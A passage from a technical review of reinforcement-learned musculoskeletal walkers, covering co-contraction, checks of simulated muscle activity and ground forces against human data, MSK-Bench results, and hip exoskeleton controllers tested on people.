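One objection is that the study measures effort by squared activation, which heavily penalises short, strong bursts. Suppose that without co-contraction one muscle stays off and the other is active at 0.8 for a tenth of the time. The average sum of squares is 0.064. If a constant activation of 0.1 in both muscles reduces the bursts to 0.6, the average falls to 0.055. But the total activation, a closer measure of energy use, rises from 0.08 to 0.25. In the pendulum, too, co-contraction lowered the peaks of activity and raised the activity between them. The study therefore shows that co-contraction can minimise squared effort, but not that it saves metabolic energy. Koelewijn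 and Van Den Bogert themselves cite evidence that it increases the energy needed to walk with a below-knee prosthesis.

The disturbances were also extreme, reaching 100 N m in the task above, while gravity exerts at most about 5 N m on the rod. The researchers chose the numbers to show that the effect exists, not to imitate a human joint. They also found that stronger muscles need less co-contraction, so the right amount for a walker depends on muscle strengths that modellers often don't know well.

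In *Co-contraction embodies uncertainty*, Berret, Verdel and colleagues (2024) treat co-contraction as a command that the nervous system plans in advance to cope with random disturbances and slow feedback. Their model predicts how the best level of co-contraction depends on the uncertainty of the task.

### Telling useful stiffness from waste

The pendulum suggests that most learned walkers have little legitimate need for co-contraction. Their policies usually observe the body's exact state without a nerve delay, as Schumacher and colleagues note of MuJoCo in the DEP-RL paper. The 2025 walkers crossed rough ground with little muscle activity, which supports the same conclusion. In such a simulator, heavy co-contraction is more likely to be left over from early training, or to be stiffness that the policy uses because the reward doesn't penalize it. Only the stiffness is strictly an exploit,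 since leftover activity doesn't increase the reward.

A researcher could separate these cases by relaxing opposed muscles together. In the example joint, subtracting 0.4 from both activations turns 0.6 and 0.4 into 0.2 and 0 without changing the torque. In a moving joint, the two reductions would have to be equal in torque rather than in activation. If the walker then copes as well as before, on flat ground and when pushed, the extra activity was wasted. If it falls, the stiffness was helping, but perhaps only because the policy had come to rely on it. The pendulum's controller reacted more weakly when it could co-contract, so removing co-contraction without letting the controller adjust would have exaggerated the benefit. A fair comparison would retrain the relaxed walker until it is as robust as the original, then compare their total effort. Stiffness that lowers the total is useful by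 Koelewijn and Van Den Bogert's standard.

Another test is to vary the uncertainty. Useful co-contraction should increase with stronger pushes, longer delays or stricter demands on precision, and should fade when the researcher removes them. There is no reason to expect leftover activity to vary with the difficulty of the task. If stiffness disappears as soon as the reward penalizes effort realistically, even with realistic delays and pushes, the policy was probably using it only because the earlier reward did not penalize it.

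The amount of uncertainty may affect the movement as well as the muscle activity. With a nerve delay, the pendulum that could co-contract stayed slightly closer to upright most of the time but swung further after the largest knocks. A walker trained without delays or disturbances could therefore have the wrong gait as well as too little co-contraction, and a stronger effort penalty would not correct that.

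## Checking muscle activity and forces as well as movement

A learned walker can move like a person even when its feet hit the ground too hard, its joints receive the wrong torques or its muscles work several times harder than necessary. Comparing joint angles doesn't reveal these faults, so researchers need separate measurements, each of which misses something.

### What each measurement detects

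Brief errors in force barely change a body's movement. If only the ground supports a walker of mass $M$, the total vertical force on its feet depends on the upward acceleration $\ddot y$ of its centre of mass:

$$F_{\text{left}}+F_{\text{right}} = M(g+\ddot y)$$

Suppose a 70 kg walker lands so hard that the ground reaction force is too high by one body weight, about 690 N, for 10 milliseconds. The extra force changes the speed of the centre of mass by 0.1 metres per second, but shifts its position by only half a millimetre during the impact. A policy can correct the speed over the rest of the step, and the joint angles will look much like those of a soft landing.

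When both feet are on the ground, the motion determines only the sum of the ground forces on them, so two walkers with the same motion can load their legs differently. The moment at the ankle also depends on the centre of pressure, the point under the foot where the force acts. Moving a force of 690 N forward by 1 cm changes this moment by about 7 N m. Researchers use inverse dynamics to calculate the net joint moments from the motion, the ground forces and the centre of pressure. Because of muscle redundancy, these moments still don't determine the muscle activity.

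| Measurement | Faults it can detect | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Joint angles | Over-extended knees, crouching, trunk sway | Hard landings, co-contraction |
| Ground reaction force and centre of pressure | Hard landings, uneven loading, weak push-off | Poor sharing of work between muscles |
| Joint moments | Too much or too little net torque | Co-contraction |
| Average activation | Co-contraction, muscles that never rest | Activity at the wrong time |
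| EMG timing | Activity at the wrong time | Too much activity, if the curves are scaled |

Activation is the hardest of these to compare with measurements from people. The voltage of an EMG signal depends on the electrodes and skin as well as the muscle, so researchers need a reference to scale it against, such as the signal during the person's strongest contraction.

### Copying the motion but not the forces

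Liu, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Motion Imitation*, tested whether a policy that copies a person's motion also reproduces the forces. They recorded a healthy man walking on a treadmill at 1.2 metres per second and trained a simulated body with his proportions to copy him. The body was torque-driven, with a spring and damper at each joint. The policy could also push and twist the pelvis directly, but was penalised for doing so.

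The researchers trained a policy for 700 iterations with a reward for motion alone, then continued from that policy with each of four different rewards for 200 iterations.

| Reward | Error in centre of pressure, as a share of foot length |
|---|---|
| Motion only | 38.3% |
| Motion and ground force | 32.8% |
| Motion and centre of pressure | 21.8% |
| All three | 21.4% |

All four policies completed the walk without falling, and the motion part of the reward stayed between 0.93 and 0.95 out of 1. But the motion-only walker struck the ground abruptly, made contact at the wrong times and had joint moments far from the man's. Adding either force measurement to the reward significantly reduced the errors in the hip, knee and ankle moments.

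On a foot 26 cm long, an error of 38.3% is about 10 cm, which at full body weight changes the ankle torque by nearly 70 N m. Even the best policy, which used all three terms, had a large error of about 5.6 cm, which changes the torque by about 38 N m.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the motion-only policy lost more energy at each impact in exchange for a more stable gait. If so, the hard landing was an exploit, because the reward did not penalise impacts.

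The improvements are less surprising than the failure, because the researchers tested the policy against the same ground forces they had rewarded it for matching, and calculated the man's joint moments from those forces. The failure shows that a close match in motion doesn't guarantee the right forces, at least for one person at one speed. The direct help at the pelvis makes such a mismatch easier, because the ground no longer has to supply all the external force.

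This experiment can't show whether muscles would have prevented the fault. Liu and colleagues suspect that the lack of muscles made the joint moments jerky, since real muscle filters out rapid changes in force.

### Different muscle activity in the same walk

Copying recorded motion constrains a gait more tightly than an effort cost does, because it penalises every visible departure from human movement, including those the designer didn't foresee. But it constrains muscle activity only indirectly.

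Simos, Chiappa and Mathis (2025), in *KINESIS*, trained muscle-driven bodies with up to 290 muscles on 1.8 hours of recorded locomotion, then used the learned skills for other tasks, such as walking to a target and taking football penalties. They report that the muscle activity correlates well with human EMG. Li and colleagues, a team that includes Simos and Mathis, later put these correlations at roughly 0 to 0.45, which is a loose match, but noted that controllers trained without imitation matched EMG much less well.

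Li and colleagues found a similar gap in their own imitation system, MuscleMimic. In walking, its joint angles had a mean correlation of 0.90 with human joint angles from two other datasets, and its joint moments had a correlation of 0.79 with those from one of those datasets. For muscle activity, the correlations ranged from 0.2 to 0.6 across muscles and separately trained policies. They varied with the random seed and with how the reward balanced accurate tracking against energy use.

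EMG varies from person to person, so a correlation below 1 isn't necessarily a fault. Li and colleagues therefore compared the EMG of different people. For the best-matched muscles, the policy's activations correlated with people's EMG about as well as different people's EMG correlated with each other. For most muscles, the policy also did about as well as static optimisation, a standard calculation that finds the least-effort activations for each instant of a recorded movement.

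In *Scaling Whole-Body Human Musculoskeletal Behavior Emulation for Specificity and Diversity*, Wei, Zuo and colleagues (2026) showed how much muscle activity can vary when the motion doesn't. They trained 50 policies on a body with 700 muscles to copy one man's walk. Some were rewarded only for copying the motion, some were also penalized for muscle effort, and some were also rewarded for matching his EMG from ten muscle groups.

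| Training objective | Mean correlation with EMG | Range across muscles | Correlation with ground force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion only | 0.479 | 0.006 to 0.897 | 0.853 |
| Motion and low effort | 0.566 | 0.232 to 0.877 | 0.840 |
| Motion and EMG | 0.973 | 0.907 to 0.995 | 0.833 |

The three groups had nearly identical joint angles, and the group with the least human-like muscle activity had a slightly higher correlation with the measured ground force. Neither check could have identified the policies with the most human-like muscle activity.

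The effort penalty raised the average correlation by only 0.09, although it helped the worst-matched muscle more. It may have improved muscle activity more than this suggests, because a drop in constant background activity doesn't affect the correlation. *Optimizing Human Gait by Reducing Metabolic Cost with Imitation Learning* reports that a similar combination, imitation with a metabolic term, improved both muscle activation patterns and ground forces compared with traditional methods.

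Wei and colleagues point out that the correlation of 0.973 is not independent validation, because the policies were trained on the same EMG they were tested against. The result does show that the body model can walk with human-like activity in these ten muscle groups, though with some loss of accuracy at joints such as the ankle. The body model therefore can't be the only cause of the low correlations under the motion-only reward. A fairer test of the EMG-trained policies would leave some recorded muscles out of the reward and check whether their activity also became more human-like. Most of the 700 muscles would still have no recording to match.

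### How scaling and shifting hide errors

Many of these comparisons use Pearson's correlation, which measures how similarly two curves rise and fall but ignores their scale and any constant offset. Min-max normalisation, which rescales each curve to run from 0 to 1, removes the same information from a graph.

Suppose a person's muscle has one smooth burst in each stride, with an activation of

$$a(t)=0.15+0.15\cos(2\pi t),$$

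where $t$ runs from 0 to 1 over the stride. The table compares this curve with several simulated ones. The last column gives the mean squared activation.

| Simulated muscle | Correlation | Correlation after the best shift | Mean squared activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the person's | 1 | 1 | 0.034 |
| Three times as active | 1 | 1 | 0.304 |
| Raised by a constant 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.314 |
| A quarter of a stride late | 0 | 1 | 0.034 |
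| Half a stride late | −1 | 1 | 0.034 |

Ordinary correlation does not reveal a ninefold increase in effort, but it does reveal muscles that activate late. If the researcher first shifts the simulated curve along the stride to find the best fit, the correlation reveals neither fault. In a 1.1-second stride, a delay of a quarter of a stride is about 0.28 seconds, long enough for a calf muscle to push off after the foot has left the ground.

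Ou and colleagues use both steps in MSK-Bench. They normalise each muscle's curve, average it over strides, and shift it to the position with the highest correlation. They state that the result reflects the curve's shape, not its absolute amplitude or timing. Real muscle curves are less regular than the example, so shifting won't always produce a perfect match, but the best shift never lowers the score.

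Shifting is reasonable when two recordings mark the start of the stride differently. Using the same shift for all muscles would correct that difference and preserve the order in which they switch on, while shifting each muscle separately would also hide errors in that order. Reporting the size of the shift and the unshifted correlation would let readers judge the timing. An activation measure would show any excess effort.

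Differences in processing also make scores from separate studies hard to compare. MSK-Bench reports a correlation of 0.77 for one of its runners, while Lee and colleagues found 0.42 for their sprinter. The runners had different speeds, muscles and reference data, so these scores don't show which runner used its muscles more like a person.

### Success and muscle agreement in MSK-Bench

MSK-Bench has 22 tasks for a body with 416 muscles. Six involve holding a posture, such as squatting; six involve locomotion, such as walking, running and crawling; and ten involve terrain or objects, such as stairs and doors. An attempt succeeds if the body achieves the goal, stays up and meets the safety conditions, even if it doesn't move or use its muscles like a person.

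Ou and colleagues trained four reinforcement-learning methods separately on each task. Two are general-purpose algorithms, SAC and proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The others are DEP-RL, which adds coordinated exploration, and DynSyn with SAC, which controls muscles in groups.

| Tasks | DynSyn with SAC | DEP-RL | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posture (6) | 57.3% | 50.3% | 42.3% | 0% |
| Locomotion (6) | 81.3% | 41.3% | 0% | 0% |
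| Terrain and objects (10) | 31.2% | 51.4% | 2.8% | 7.4% |
| All 22 | 52.0% | 48.4% | 12.8% | 3.4% |
| Tasks with any success | 16 | 22 | 4 | 1 |

The general-purpose algorithms failed at every locomotion task, which fits the earlier evidence that independent noise explores poorly with many muscles. DynSyn and DEP-RL had similar averages, but DynSyn was about twice as successful at locomotion. DEP-RL did better with terrain and objects and had some success on every task.

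Ou and colleagues then tested whether improving a policy's success also makes its muscle activity more like a human's. They started from the trained MuscleMimic policy, which failed every attempt at the stairs. They kept it fixed and trained a second network to add limited corrections to its muscle commands. They also changed the objectives. On the stairs, for example, the policy no longer had to match the recorded height of the pelvis, and the reference motion slowed to half speed when the body was more than 0.4 metres from it horizontally.

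| Task | Success before and after | EMG correlation before and after | EMG correlation with DEP-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 100%, 100% | 0.71, 0.69, 0.63 before; 0.75, 0.80, 0.67 after | Not given |
| Running | 90%, 100% | 0.43, 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Stairs | 0%, 100% | 0.51, 0.52 | 0.56 |

The scores for different tasks are not directly comparable, because the walking scores are for three selected muscles, while the running scores are averages over 11 recordings and the stairs scores are averages over 12 muscles.

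On the stairs, a policy that always failed and one that always succeeded had almost the same EMG score. The adapted policy also followed the reference motion much more closely, as its tracking error fell from about 11 to 6 degrees. DEP-RL scored slightly higher on EMG than either policy, although it had no recorded motion to copy. A correlation of 0.5 might not mean much if unrelated muscle curves score about the same after the best shift, so that baseline would be useful to know.

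For running, success, EMG correlation and joint tracking all improved, but the peak ground force fell only from 6.40 to 6.07 times body weight, even though training included a soft penalty on vertical forces above 2.5 times body weight. For the 84 kg MyoFullBody model, the remaining peak is about 5,000 N. A runner can therefore complete the task with a fairly high EMG correlation while landing with an extreme force. The peak may have been very brief, which would explain why it had so little effect on the motion.

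Averages over muscles can also hide large differences between them. Ou and colleagues tested a walking policy whose commands passed through a compressed set of values learned from an expert policy. Compared with ordinary reward-based training, this raised the EMG correlation from 0.84 to 0.95 for the biceps femoris, a hamstring, but lowered it from 0.73 to 0.21 for the vastus lateralis, at the front of the thigh.

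In the powerlifting task, the activation level looks suspicious even without a human recording for comparison. The summed activation of the trunk and back muscles was 30.1 with a weight of 0.05 kg, 50.4 with 5 kg and 46.0 with 10 kg. A load 200 times heavier raised the activation by only about half, so most of the activation wasn't used to lift the weight. Some of it must support the body, but some may be unnecessary co-contraction.

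### Lower activation and earlier falls

Lower muscle activation isn't always an improvement either. Ou and colleagues let two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-6 Astra, adjust the reward weights during training, and compared the resulting policies with one trained under fixed weights. All three used DEP-RL, with the same training budget and the same limit on the total size of the reward weights.

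| Who set the reward weights | Steps before falling | Tracking error | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | 417 | 0.4446 | 0.4769 |
| DeepSeek | 247 | 0.4355 | 0.3999 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 360 | 0.4324 | 0.3879 |

With GPT-6 Astra's weights, activation was 19% lower than with fixed weights, but the body fell 14% sooner. With DeepSeek's weights, activation was 16% lower and the body fell 41% sooner. A ranking by activation or tracking error would put the fixed-weight policy last, although it stayed up longest.

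Ou and colleagues advise comparing activation only between successful policies that behave similarly. This comparison shows why, since a policy that relaxes the muscles it needs for balance uses less effort until it falls. Activation is also high in all three cases. If the table reports mean squared activation, the benchmark's usual measure, then 0.48 is close to the 0.45 in the earlier example of muscles receiving rapid random commands.

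Tracking error can also make behaviour look better than it is. In a separate test, GPT-6 Astra set the muscle excitations itself, five times per second and without any training. On the stairs, the body fell after 0.8 seconds but never met the benchmark's criterion for diverging from the reference motion.

### Exoskeletons tested on people

EMG measures only a few muscles, but researchers can estimate a person's total energy use from the oxygen and carbon dioxide in their breath. Two studies from 2026 used this method to test a hip exoskeleton with controllers trained in simulation. In both, one policy moved a muscle-driven body and another controlled the exoskeleton's motors, and the two adapted to each other during training.

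Yuan, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Co-Adaptive Hip Exoskeleton Control*, used a body with 304 muscle actuators. The reward for the exoskeleton included the term

$$r_{\text{energy}}=\max\left(1-\frac{\dot E}{150\ \text{W}},\ -5\right),$$

where $\dot E$ is the modelled metabolic power of the 92 actuators that bend or straighten the hips. They calculated it with Uchida and colleagues' version of Umberger's model. A second controller also had a reward for pushing the hips in the direction they were already moving.

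*Staged Multi-Agent Training for Human-Exoskeleton Co-Adaptation* (2026) describes an earlier controller trained with a simpler, 26-muscle body. Yuan and colleagues report that the reward for its motors depended on the direction and smoothness of their power, not on metabolic energy.

Eight healthy adults tried the earlier controller and Yuan and colleagues' purely metabolic one in the same session, walking on a treadmill at 1.25 metres per second. Neither controller was tuned to the individual wearer. The device weighed 5.94 kg, so the researchers also measured the energy people used while wearing it unpowered. The energy values exclude the energy used in standing.

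| Comparison | Metabolic controller, simulated | Metabolic controller, measured | Earlier controller, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpowered device and no device | Not given | +13.1% | +13.1% |
| Active and unpowered device | Not given | −18.3% | −19.7% |
| Active device and no device | −13.8% | −7.4% | −9.1% |

All eight people used less energy with the metabolic controller active than with the device unpowered. Six of them also used less than when they walked without the device. But the average saving compared with walking without the device, 7.4%, was not statistically significant.

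The predicted saving of 13.8% was in the same direction as the measured one, but they aren't measures of the same thing. Even an exact match would have been partly luck, because the simulation covered 31 muscle actuators in each leg, while the measurement covered the whole body. The simulated motors could also produce 18 N m, while the real ones were limited to 12, and the simulated body walked more slowly, at about 1.14 metres per second.

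The simulated hips also bent only slightly further with assistance, whereas people's hips bent about 20 degrees further. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that part of the measured saving may come from this change in gait. In the earlier study, people used more energy with the unpowered device, whereas several hip muscles in the simulation became less active between the first two training stages.

The measured savings show that a controller trained on a simulated body can help people who weren't part of its training, but not that the metabolic model is accurate, because the earlier controller had no metabolic reward and saved about as much energy. Both controllers pushed the hips in the direction of movement almost all the time, which could save energy under many muscle models. Yuan and colleagues also cite an exoskeleton that was trained with an activation cost and reduced energy use by 24.3%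 compared with no device, although it weighed about half as much as theirs.

A better test of the model would be to compare the two rewards on the same people. In simulation, the purely metabolic controller saved 13.8% and the one with the added power term saved 8.8%, but Yuan and colleagues tested only the metabolic controller on people. If the metabolic controller also saved more energy in people, that would support the simulated ranking. Yuan and colleagues caution that a different metabolic model might rank the controllers differently.

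EMG could also test a prediction about the hip flexors. With the metabolic controller, the average activation of the simulated hip flexors rose at some points in the stride, although their metabolic power fell by 24% over the whole stride. An activation penalty might discourage this strategy, while a metabolic cost would favour it. The difference may partly come from averaging, because average activation counts every actuator equally, while larger muscles count for more in metabolic power. Yuan and colleagues did not record EMG, so they could not check whether people's muscles changed in the same way.

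Even if both predictions were confirmed, this would support the model only for gaits close to normal walking. Yuan and colleagues' simulated body made limited adjustments to a reference walking cycle, and the reward for its policy penalised over-extended knees. Their experiment therefore can't show whether a metabolic cost would prevent strange gaits in a walker with no reference motion to follow.
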